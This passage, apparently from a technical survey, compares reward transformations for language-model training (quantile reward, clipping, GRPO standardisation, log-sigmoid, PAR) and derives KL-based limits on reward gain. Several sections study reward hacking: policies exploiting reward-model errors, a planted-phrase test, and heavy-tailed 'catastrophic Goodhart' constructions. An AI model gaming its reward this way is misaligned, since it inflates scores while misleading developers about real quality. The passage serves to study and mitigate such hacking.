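| Llama, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
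| Llama, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama, LeetCode | 20.9% | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

QRPO came first or tied for first on every chat task by this measure, but its advantage was clear only with Llama. Without the length correction, training Mistral on Magpie-Air gave a win rate of 46.6% with QRPO and almost 50% with DPO or SimPO. By ArmoRM's uncorrected scores, QRPO did not come first on any of the four chat tasks. The length correction lowered the win rate of the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback with QRPO from 65.6% to 49.8%.

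The paper's error ranges cover only part of the uncertainty. Matrenok and colleagues repeated the sampling of test answers three times for the reward scores, but lacked the resources to repeat each training run. A small lead could therefore be due to chance variation in training.

#### How many reference responses were enough?

When the training responses came from the starting model itself, the trained model's reward rose steadily with the number of reference responses, n. Such responses fall throughout the reference distribution, and a larger sample estimates their quantiles more precisely. With Magpie-Air's original responses, one or three reference scores gave nearly the best result. Most of those responses scored above almost everything the starting model wrote, so further samples changed their estimated quantiles little.

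The chat experiments in the table used one reference response per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback. With one reference (n = 1), the estimated quantile is 1 if a response scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. The Magpie-Air models were therefore trained on the outcome of a single random comparison, so their results provide little evidence about the value of an accurate rank.

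The penalty weights were also very small. The Llama model for Magpie-Air used β = 0.0003. At that value and with n = 1, the loss is lowest when the policy makes a winning response about 3,300 times as likely and multiplies the probability of a losing one by e^(−3,325). Training stops long before the policy reaches the second target. At the start, the error in the loss is about 0.002 for a winning response and −0.998 for a losing one. Other things being equal, a losing response therefore changes the policy roughly 400 times as strongly, and the policy learns almost entirely by making poor responses less likely.

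Matrenok and colleagues varied β on a dataset where the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the others 0.45. With β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the others less likely. With β of 0.01 or below, both became less likely. They attribute the success of small values to generalisation: if the probability of bad responses falls more than that of good ones, the model shifts towards even better responses that are not in the data. However, the loss does not control which responses gain probability, and models trained with these small values improved quickly but later deteriorated sharply. They consider such values unsuitable for training a model for many tasks at once.

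#### What the comparison leaves open

No experiment compared QRPO's regression on quantiles with the same regression on raw rewards. REBEL uses raw rewards, but it also learns from pairs, so either difference could explain its lower scores. For DPO and SimPO, the responses that the trained policy favoured most over the starting model also tended to be longer. QRPO and REBEL did not show this pattern. REBEL does not use quantiles, so the improvement probably comes from using ArmoRM's scores directly. ArmoRM's developers trained it to reduce its preference for length, and a label that records only the winner may lose part of that correction.

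Matrenok and colleagues also compared QRPO only with methods that train on stored data, not with methods such as GRPO, which generate new responses during training.

### QRPO on programming problems

The LeetCode experiment tests the quantile more fully, with 20 reference solutions for each of about 2,600 training problems. Those solutions were also the training data. For DPO and SimPO, Matrenok and colleagues split each problem's solutions into ten random pairs and labelled the solution with the higher pass rate in each pair as the winner. REBEL used the difference between the two pass rates, and QRPO used each solution's rank.

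The model trained with QRPO passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% for the starting model. Training the starting model only to imitate correct solutions lowered its average to 18.8%. The scores came from running the programs, not from a learned judge. QRPO's lead over DPO is 2.5 percentage points, and repeated sampling of answers gave standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4 points. The final test had only about 114 problems, and a different selection could change the gap further. The larger gap between QRPO and REBEL suggests that using the raw pass rate, as REBEL does, was not an advantage here, although the two methods differ in more than the reward.

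### InfAlign-CTRL

Balashankar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, used the quantile reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method, InfAlign-CTRL, estimates the quantile from 100 reference responses per prompt, counting each tie as half. It then transforms the quantile with a function suited to how the model will be used and trains with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The policy, reference model and reward model were all based on Google's PaLM-2 S.

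The tasks were helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogues collected by the AI company Anthropic, and summaries of Reddit posts. The judge, a reward model based on the larger PaLM-2 M, agreed with human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs, about as often as human raters agree with one another. But it learned from the same preference datasets as the training reward model, so the two may make the same mistakes.

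This experiment isolates the effect of the reward better than the QRPO comparison, because one of the baselines was PPO on the raw reward. The others were IPO and two forms of best-of-N distillation, BOND and BonBon. Balashankar and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 0.09 and compared win rates at similar divergences from the reference model. With the plain quantile reward, InfAlign-CTRL had higher win rates than the baselines on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar ones on summarisation. On helpfulness, the judge also gave it a higher average raw score, so optimising ranks did not lower the average score in this case.

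#### Gains when users sample several times

The other experiments applied a selection step to both the trained model and the reference model, then measured win rates. For helpfulness and summarisation, this step kept the best of four responses, and the reward was exp(10u). For harmlessness, it kept the worst of four, as an attacker would, and the reward was −exp(−10u).

| Task | Selection | Largest gain over the best competing method |
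|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best of 4 | 3% |
| Harmlessness | Worst of 4 | 5% |
| Summarisation | Best of 4 | 8% |

These are the largest gains at any point on the curves of win rate against divergence, so typical gains were smaller. The gains on helpfulness and summarisation were larger with the best of 32 responses than with the best of four. On helpfulness, exp(5u) worked better for the best of two and exp(10u) for the best of four, as the toy-model calculations had predicted.

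The method also helped with a selection rule that samples responses until one scores above the reference model's 85th percentile, up to 32 attempts.

Balashankar and colleagues ran one comparison of InfAlign-CTRL with GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt from each response's reward. They restricted GRPO to a single round with a fixed sampling model and gave both methods the same number of scored responses. The two had similar ordinary win rates, but InfAlign-CTRL did better with best-of-four selection, for which GRPO has no special adjustment.

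Drawing and scoring the reference responses took about 29% of the total training computation. The share was this low because training made the equivalent of 80 passes over the data. If a pass takes three times as much computation as generating and scoring one response per prompt, the reference responses take 100 units and the 80 passes take 240. With one pass, the reference responses would account for 97% of the total.

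#### Does ranking reduce reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when a policy obtains high scores by exploiting errors in the reward. Balashankar and colleagues tested whether calibration, their term for converting scores to quantiles, makes such errors less likely. They added a phrase to the start of every preferred response in the reward model's training data, using "Sure" for helpfulness and a standard refusal for harmlessness. In the test data, they added the phrase to the worse response instead, so a reward model that relied on it would score that response higher. The calibrated reward models scored the better response higher more often than the uncalibrated ones did.

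Converting rewards to quantiles cannot by itself explain this result, because accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt depends only on which response scores higher, and exact quantiles preserve that order. The difference must come from something else, such as how the calibrated models were fitted or errors in the estimated quantiles. The test also involved no policy training. Training a policy on exact quantiles would still favor a response with the telltale phrase if the raw reward ranked it first, although the quantile reward's limited range would restrict how much probability that response could gain.

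## How do clipping, sigmoid and standardisation differ from the quantile reward?

The quantile reward requires scored reference responses for every prompt and discards how far apart the raw scores are. Of the simpler maps developers use, clipping and the sigmoid confine the reward to a fixed range, while the log-sigmoid sets only an upper limit. Standardisation sets no limit unless the mean and standard deviation come from the same small group of responses that it rescales.

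### Clipping

Clipping with a floor a and a ceiling b replaces the raw reward r with

min(max(r, a), b).

The clipped reward is bounded above and below but not strictly increasing, because all responses above the ceiling tie. The optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective therefore gives these responses the same relative probabilities as the reference model does. With a ceiling of 5, responses that score 6 and 600 become more likely by the same factor. An outlier does not affect any other response's reward.

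Clipping at fixed limits requires no samples from the reference model, but its effect depends on the arbitrary level of the raw scores. If scores run from 0 to 4 on one prompt and from 6 to 10 on another, a ceiling of 5 changes nothing on the first prompt and removes every difference on the second. A developer can instead set the limits one standard deviation either side of a running mean of recent scores. About 32% of normally distributed scores then fall outside the limits. As the policy learns to score higher, the running mean and the ceiling both rise, so the policy can keep gaining reward by raising its raw scores.

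### Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation

Standardisation replaces r with (r − μ)/s, where μ is a mean and s a standard deviation. If the developer estimates both from reference responses and then fixes them for each prompt, the transformation is linear and strictly increasing, with no upper or lower limit. It changes the optimal policy only in the way that multiplying the penalty weight β by s would. A heavy-tailed reward stays heavy-tailed. For the Pareto distribution with P(R > t) = 1/t², the variance is infinite, so there is no finite true standard deviation to use as s.

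Standardisation makes prompts more alike. If scores are normally distributed, the optimal policy diverges from the reference model by the same amount on every prompt. This is also true of the quantile reward, but the divergence is much higher with standardisation (50 compared with 1.3 at β = 0.1).

### Standardising within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) is now a standard part of language-model training, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). For each prompt, it draws G responses from the current policy, not the reference model, and computes the advantage of each one:

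Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s, with s² = (1/G)·Σⱼ(rⱼ − r̄)²,

where r̄ is the group's average reward. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is 0.

No advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size. To see why, let d₁ be one response's deviation from the group average. The G deviations add up to zero, so d₁ equals minus the sum of the other G − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

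d₁² ≤ (G − 1)·(d₂² + … + d_G²) = (G − 1)·(G·s² − d₁²).

Moving the d₁² terms to one side gives d₁² ≤ (G − 1)·s², so |d₁|/s is at most √(G − 1). This cap is 2.65 for groups of 8 and 7.9 for groups of 64. A response reaches it when the other G − 1 scores are all equal.

Standardisation caps an outlier's own advantage, but the outlier still changes the advantages of the other responses in its group, as *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows. Suppose eight responses score 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7. The first seven have advantages from −1.53 to 1.09. If the eighth scored 1,000 instead, the other seven would all have advantages between −0.39 and −0.37, and training would discourage the response that scored 6 almost as strongly as the one that scored 0.

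An ordinary response can also reach the cap. If seven responses tie and the eighth scores higher by any amount, its advantage is 2.65. Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G when computing s², which lowers this to the 2.47 given in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026). When k of the G answers are right and the rest are wrong, a right answer has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates, so a single right answer (k = 1) always reaches the cap.

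The squared advantages in a group add up to G unless all the scores are equal, so standardisation magnifies small differences as well as limiting large ones. This is harmful when the small differences are mostly noise. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division by s improved the quality and variety of responses when training used a Bradley–Terry reward, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents trained with a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Once that reward accounted for most of the variation in a group, its weight cancelled out in the standardisation. The measured advantages reached 5 to 9 in groups of up to 200 steps, where the cap is about 14.

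#### Why GRPO does not apply one fixed transformation

A fixed transformation gives each raw score one value, whereas under GRPO a score's advantage depends on the group it is in. A score of 3 has a positive advantage in a group that averages 2 and a negative one in a group that averages 4. Averaging the advantage over all possible groups gives each score a single value, but this value depends on the group size and changes as the policy learns.

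*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) works out the advantage for groups of two and for very large groups. In a group of two, the better response gets 1 and the worse gets −1, however far apart their scores are. The average advantage of a response is then 2q − 1, where q is its quantile among the current policy's responses. GRPO with pairs therefore uses a quantile reward whose comparison model changes as the policy is trained. In very large groups, the average advantage approaches (r − μ)/s, where r is the response's score and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the current policy's scores. This is linear in r and unbounded. For group sizes in between, the average advantage is neither a rank nor a linear function of r. For rewards that include a bonus for diverse answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that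 the distortion from dividing by s has no closed form and does not change steadily with group size.

Vojnovic and Yun show that, once training has settled, GRPO's original penalty acts like KL(π_ref ‖ π), the usual KL penalty with the two models swapped. The settled policy multiplies a response's reference probability by 1/(1 − A/β), where A is the response's average advantage, instead of by an exponential. Every response's average advantage must therefore be below β. If groups contain two responses, β = 0.04 and there is a single best response, that response's average advantage is 1 minus its probability, so its probability must exceed 96%.

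With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by s changes how much each prompt matters. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the gradient of p by this standard deviation gives the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), so in the limit of large groups GRPO maximises the average of that function instead of the average success rate. A small gain at p = 1% counts about five times as much as the same gain at p = 50%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group average does not affect the objective, so the change comes from the division alone.

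This division can make a model overconfident when it is trained to forecast. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, a group of forecasts lies close to 90%, and the reward is minus the squared error. If the event happens, raising a forecast increases the reward at a rate of 0.2. If it does not, raising the forecast reduces the reward at a rate of 1.8. Since 0.9 × 0.2 equals 0.1 × 1.8, the two effects cancel on average and the forecasts stay near 90%. Standardisation makes the effects equally large, so the more frequent outcome pushes forecasts towards 100%. In *AlphaBet* (2026), the standardised versions became overconfident, and removing the division significantly improved a model's probability forecasts without significantly changing its accuracy.

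### The log-sigmoid and the probability that a response is good

Wang and colleagues proposed a transformation in 2024 that starts from a definition of what training should achieve. Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response for the same prompt. The ideal policy would produce the reference model's responses conditional on their being good. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are proportional to

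π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y).

Raising the second factor to the power 1/β lets the developer control how strongly training favours good responses. The optimal policy for a reward u is proportional to π_ref · exp(u/β), and the two expressions agree when u = log P(good | x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, P(good | x, y) is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score, so the required reward is

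u = log σ(r − r_ref).

This function is strictly increasing and always below 0, but it has no lower limit. Well below the reference score, it is almost exactly r − r_ref, so the differences between bad responses are nearly the same as in the raw reward. Well above the reference score, it is about −exp(−(r − r_ref)). A response 5 points above the reference therefore has a reward of −0.007, and raising its score without limit would add only 0.007. The partition function Z is never more than 1, however heavy the upper tail of the raw reward.

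If "good" instead means outscoring a random response from the reference model, the same argument leads to the logarithm of the quantile, the reward that can reproduce best-of-N. The log-sigmoid compares each response with a fixed one rather than a random one, and it allows for randomness in human choices.

If r_ref is too low, most transformed rewards are already near 0, leaving little room for improvement. If it is too high, nearly all responses lie on the straight part of the curve and the transformation has almost no effect. Wang and colleagues recommend the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. They estimate this percentile by drawing 64 responses per prompt, training models to predict the mean and standard deviation, and assuming the scores are normally distributed. A few extreme scores could therefore push the estimate far too high.

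#### Combining several rewards

Developers often want a response to be both helpful and harmless, and use a separate reward model for each property. Adding the raw rewards lets a high score on one property compensate for a low score on the other. Suppose response A has a 90% chance of being good on each property, and response B has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The sums of their log-odds are equal, so the raw rewards do not favour A over B in training.

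If judgements of the two properties are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on both is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref).

Adding the transformed rewards therefore favours responses that satisfy every property. Response A has an 81% chance of being good on both, compared with 45% for B, so with β = 1 training multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.8. According to *MPO* (2025), most work on several objectives normalises each reward first, often by standardising it. This puts the rewards on a common scale, but a very high reward on one property can still make up for a failure on another.

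The logarithm's lack of a lower limit is useful here. If one response has a 99% chance of being helpful and a 0.1% chance of being harmless, and another has a 50% chance of each, adding sigmoids scores them almost equally, at 0.991 and 1.000, because failing on one property can lower the sum by at most 1. Adding the logarithms of the sigmoids favours the balanced response by a factor of about 250 at β = 1. But the assumption that the two properties are independent can fail. If the same labellers find the same responses both unhelpful and harmful, the product of the probabilities understates the chance of satisfying both properties.

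#### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The policy was a small version of Google's PaLM-2, and the reward models had 220 million parameters. They varied the penalty weight and compared policies at similar divergences from the starting model. They evaluated the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a prompted PaLM-2 model.

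According to both judges, the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than the raw reward on each task and at every divergence. At a similar divergence, it also produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. Policies trained on raw rewards learned to write lists when asked for help and to recommend a doctor or therapist when asked about harmful subjects, and the transformation made both much less common. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected, because it does not change the optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid without the subtraction gave worse results than the raw reward.

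To train for both properties, they compared the sum of transformed rewards with the best of several weighted sums of raw rewards. They counted a response as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better with PPO and with best-of-N for N up to 191. The best-of-N gain must come from the way the rewards combine, because transforming a single reward cannot change which response best-of-N selects. When two rewards are added, transforming them first can change which response has the highest sum.

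### The sigmoid of reward minus a reference reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), scores M reference responses r₁, …, r_M and uses

(1/M) · Σₘ σ(r − rₘ).

For fixed reference scores, the PAR reward lies between 0 and 1 and strictly increases with the response's score. A response with an extremely high score receives a reward of almost 1 and does not affect the rewards of other responses. If it is one of the M references, however, it lowers every reward by at most 1/M. With many references, PAR approaches the average Bradley–Terry probability of beating the reference model. Unlike the quantile reward, this probability depends on the scale of the raw scores.

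Fu and colleagues argue that a training reward should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. They want a bound because large rewards destabilise the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future rewards. They prove that the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)² if every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1. With the discount factor γ = 0.999 used in their experiments, this limit is a million, too loose to explain the results. A more useful limit comes from the fact that the PAR reward arrives only once, at the last token, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. The same limit applies to the quantile reward.

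#### Ceilings, penalties and centring

The main experiments trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on roughly 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained policy's responses with those of the starting model.

When Fu and colleagues trained without a transformation, the raw reward r kept rising while the win rate fell. They then replaced r with min(r, c) for several ceilings c, and lower ceilings reduced this reward hacking. Raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 without a transformation also lowered the raw reward and improved the win rate.

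They also compared centred functions such as σ(r − r_ref) with uncentred ones such as σ(r), and the centred versions consistently had higher win rates. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its centred scores begin near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. At 0, a sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right and made three times as steep has a slope about 680 times smaller than PAR's. The policy trained on it improved slowly and later showed reward hacking.

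#### Comparison with other methods

The table shows results after one pass through the training prompts. The length-corrected win rate is against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 prompts. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised with running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
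| Clipped at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Standardisation and running clipping failed as badly as the raw reward, which is consistent with neither having a fixed upper limit. Averaging the weights of five reward models, which does not change the reward's scale, reached 60.7%. PAR worked about as well with one reference response per prompt as with ten.

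The comparison used the same penalty weight, β = 0.005, for every method, so the cause of the gains is uncertain. Compressing the reward has the same effect as strengthening the penalty. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum divides the reward by its range, which is equivalent to multiplying β by that range. PAR's slope never exceeds 1/4, so its penalty is effectively at least four times as strong as for the raw reward. A stronger penalty reduced hacking even without a transformation, so it may explain part of PAR's advantage. The weight also helps explain the log-sigmoid's poor result, because Wang and colleagues used higher weights, from about 0.02 to 0.14, when they trained for helpfulness. At 0.005, the general limit for rewards between 0 and 1 allows a response to become exp(200) times as likely as under the reference model, so in practice the bound does not keep the policy near that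 model.

#### When reward hacking returns

In a second pass through the data, win rates fell for min–max rescaling and for the averaged reward models but stayed fairly stable for PAR. The reward model's predicted preference matched the judged win rate only up to about 0.8, or a lead of 1.4 points over the reference response. PAR still rewards the policy for going from 0.8 to 1, so it slows the policy's move into this unreliable range but doesn't prevent it.

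Fu and colleagues next trained four models on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, training on the raw reward eventually reduced the win rates of Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma2-9B's fell to zero. PAR avoided these declines. Qwen3-4B showed no clear hacking with either reward. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the comparisons for Gemma2-2B trained with PAR. Based on their judgements, the model's win rates were 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% based on GPT-5-nano's.

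PAR helped less with GRPO, and hacking reappeared. For Llama, the win rate with the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52% as the reward score rose. With PAR, the win rate also fell as the score rose, but it ended near 62%, while DPO reached about 74%. For Qwen, the raw reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% to 81%. Fu and colleagues point out that GRPO has no critic to stabilise. GRPO's standardisation also undoes much of the sigmoid's levelling off. If five responses score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 points above the reference, their sigmoid rewards differ by less than 0.007, but their standardised advantages range from −1.9 to 0.8.

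In the latest version of the paper, Fu and colleagues say PAR has a limited effect on the best win rate reached during training. They see its main advantage as keeping the win rate high for longer, so a developer need not stop training at exactly the right moment.

### The same five scores under each map

Suppose the reference model gives five responses with equal probability, and they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100. The table uses these responses as the group for standardisation and as the sample for the quantile reward, with half credit for ties. The single-reference sigmoid and the log-sigmoid use the median, 2, as the reference score. If a developer instead fitted a normal distribution to the scores and used its 85th percentile, the reference score would be 62. The log-sigmoid would then leave the four lowest scores almost exactly one point apart, as in the raw reward.

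Raising the extreme score from 100 to 1,000 would push the other four standardised values even closer together, to between −0.504 and −0.496, and shrink their min–max values tenfold, but it would not change the quantile rewards.

| Map | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 | Possible range | Strictly increasing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 | unlimited | yes |
| Clipping at −5 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | −5 to 5 | no |
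| Clipping at one standard deviation from the mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 60.6 | moves with the scores | no |
| Min–max rescaling | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 to 1 | yes |
| Standardising within the group | −0.54 | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.46 | 2.00 | −2 to 2 | yes, within one group |
| Sigmoid, one reference | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0 to 1 | yes |
| PAR, all five as references | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0 to 1 | yes |
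| Log-sigmoid | −2.13 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.31 | just below 0 | below 0, no lower limit | yes |
| Quantile reward | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 | yes, among these responses |

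## How much reward can a policy gain near the reference model if the reward is unbounded?

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy close to the reference model, and for a bounded reward closeness does limit the possible gain. Write KL for the divergence of a policy from the reference model, and call the increase in average reward over the reference model the gain. If all rewards lie in a range of width D, Pinsker's inequality gives the limit that proofs about bounded rewards rely on:

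gain ≤ D·√(KL/2).

If the reward is unbounded, D is infinite, and any limit on the gain depends on the upper tail of the reference model's scores.

### Light tails

A limit for unbounded rewards follows from the formula for the penalised optimum. No policy can push the penalised objective above β·log Z, so for every policy and every β > 0,

E_π[r] ≤ β·KL + β·log Z.

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which expresses the KL divergence in terms of averages of exponentials. In a proof, β can take whichever value gives the tightest bound, even if it differs from the weight that a developer used in training.

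If the scores are sub-Gaussian with variance parameter s², β·log Z is at most the reference model's average reward plus s²/(2β). The gain is then at most β·KL + s²/(2β). The first term grows with β and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest at β = s/√(2·KL), which gives the bound that Mroueh proves:

gain ≤ √(2s²·KL).

With s = 1, a policy can gain at most 2 points at a divergence of 2 and at most 4 points at a divergence of 8. When the scores are normal, the optimal policy reaches this limit, because its gain is s²/β and its divergence is s²/(2β²). Pinsker's bound is a special case, since rewards in a range of width D are sub-Gaussian with s = D/2. Earlier experiments found that reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence, both in reinforcement learning and with best-of-N. Mroueh attributes this to the tails of the reference model's scores and concludes that a better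 algorithm could not exceed the limit.

Somewhat heavier tails raise the limit. Mroueh also treats sub-gamma scores, which satisfy

log E[exp(λ(R − E[R]))] ≤ λ²s²/(2(1 − cλ)) for λ between 0 and 1/c.

The constant c measures how far the upper tail departs from a normal one, and the gain is at most

√(2s²·KL) + c·KL.

An exponential distribution with mean 1 meets the condition with s = c = 1. The square-root term is larger at small divergences, while at large divergences each extra nat (the natural-log unit of divergence) can add about one point of reward. Mroueh presents this as an opportunity, because a reference model with a heavier upper tail has a higher upper bound on reward. But the bound applies to the learned score, and the extra reward is worth having only if the responses deserve their high scores.

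In all these cases the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues prove this for light-tailed rewards in general, and it follows from the inequality above. A large enough β brings β·log Z arbitrarily close to the reference model's average reward, and with β fixed, a small enough divergence makes β·KL negligible.

### An exact formula for the optimal policy

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper bound with an equality for the optimal policy π*. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

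r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z.

The average of the right-hand side is β·KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + β·log Z over the optimal policy's responses, and −β·KL(π_ref ‖ π*) + β·log Z over the reference model's. Subtracting the second from the first removes Z:

gain = β·[KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

Statisticians call the sum in brackets the Jeffreys divergence. A Jeffreys divergence between a penalised solution and its reference distribution also appears in *Asymmetry of the Relative Entropy in the Regularization of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024). For the exponential distribution with mean 1 and β = 2, the two divergences are 0.307 and 0.193. They add up to 0.5, so the gain is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the rise in the average score from 1 to 2.

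The identity is compatible with Mroueh's bound, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues claim that it disproves the square-root scaling. The identity describes one policy for each β, while the bound covers every policy. For normal scores, both divergences equal s²/(2β²), so the identity gives a gain of s²/β, which is exactly √(2s²·KL). The theorem places no condition on the reward's distribution, but it assumes that π* exists, which requires a finite Z.

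A second form of the identity expresses the gain without using the optimal policy, as the covariance between r and exp(r/β)/Z over the reference model's responses. A developer can therefore estimate the gain before training by drawing n responses from the reference model, averaging their rewards with weights proportional to exp(r/β), and subtracting the unweighted average. The same samples give an estimate of the divergence.

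Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 samples per prompt to plot the highest possible reward at each divergence from the reference model, for a 7-billion-parameter model giving safe answers and a 1-billion-parameter model writing summaries. Best-of-N lay on or near this curve for every N up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search over training settings. The comparison measures how efficiently each method raises the learned score and gives little information about the quality of the responses.

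A heavy tail can also go undetected in a finite sample. The weighted average is at most the highest score in the sample, and the estimated divergence is at most log n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 samples. If the scores followed the Pareto distribution with P(R > t) = 1/t², the true gain would be infinite at every β, but the estimate would still be finite.

### Best-of-100 under five distributions

Best-of-N shows how much the tail of the reward matters at a fixed distance from the reference model. It selects responses only by rank, so for continuous scores its divergence is 3.6 for best-of-100 and 8.2 for best-of-10,000, whatever the reward distribution. But the average score of the selected responses varies enormously with the distribution.

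| Distribution of R | Reference average | Best-of-100 | Best-of-10,000 | Highest average of any policy with KL = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |
| Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Weibull, P(R > t) = exp(−√t) | 2 | 28.5 | 97 | no limit |
| Pareto, P(R > t) = 1/t² | 2 | 17.7 | 177 | no limit |

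Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected maximum of n sub-Weibull scores with index θ below 1 grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), and that Weibull scores attain this rate. When θ = 1/2, the rate is (log n)^2. The Pareto distribution lies outside the sub-Weibull class, and its expected maximum grows as √(πn), so it starts below the Weibull maximum and later overtakes it.

How close best-of-N comes to the best possible policy also depends on the tail. Best-of-100 achieves 93% of the highest possible gain for normal scores and 76% for exponential ones. The possible gain has no upper limit for the last two distributions, but best-of-100 still has a finite average because it makes no response more than 100 times as likely as before. Other policies with the same or much smaller divergence concentrate their changes on a tiny set of extreme responses.

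### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for an extreme case, in which a policy gets arbitrarily high proxy reward but its true reward is no higher than the reference model's.

Their main theorem assumes that the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, some policy then has an average score above M and a divergence from the reference model below ε.

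The proof constructs such policies. Choose a threshold t, raise the total probability of all scores above t to c/t, and scale down everything else slightly to make room. Scores above t now appear with probability c/t and are each worth more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The divergence is at most about

(c/t)·log(1/P(R > t)).

For an exponential tail, log(1/P(R > t)) equals t, so the required KL divergence stays near c nats for any high threshold t. This matches the linear term in the sub-gamma bound. For a heavy tail, log(1/P(R > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the required KL divergence falls to zero as t rises. For the Weibull distribution in the table, it is about c/√t.

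The Pareto distribution makes the bargain concrete. Only one reference response in 100 million scores above 10,000, and those that do score 20,000 on average. If a policy raises their total probability from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³, its average score goes up by about 20, from 2 to 22. Its divergence is

0.001·log(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999·log 0.999 ≈ 0.0105.

A sub-Gaussian reward with s = 1 could gain at most 0.145 at this divergence. With higher thresholds, the gain grows while the divergence shrinks:

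| Threshold | Reference probability of a higher score | New probability | Gain in raw reward | KL divergence | Gain in quantile reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 20 | 0.0105 | 0.0005 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 0.0017 | 0.00005 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 | 0.0002 | 0.000005 |

A heavier penalty cannot prevent this. Even with β = 1,000, the first policy gains 20 in reward with a penalty of 10.5, and the last gains 2,000 with a penalty of 0.24. Since the sequence continues without end, the penalised objective has no maximum at any β.

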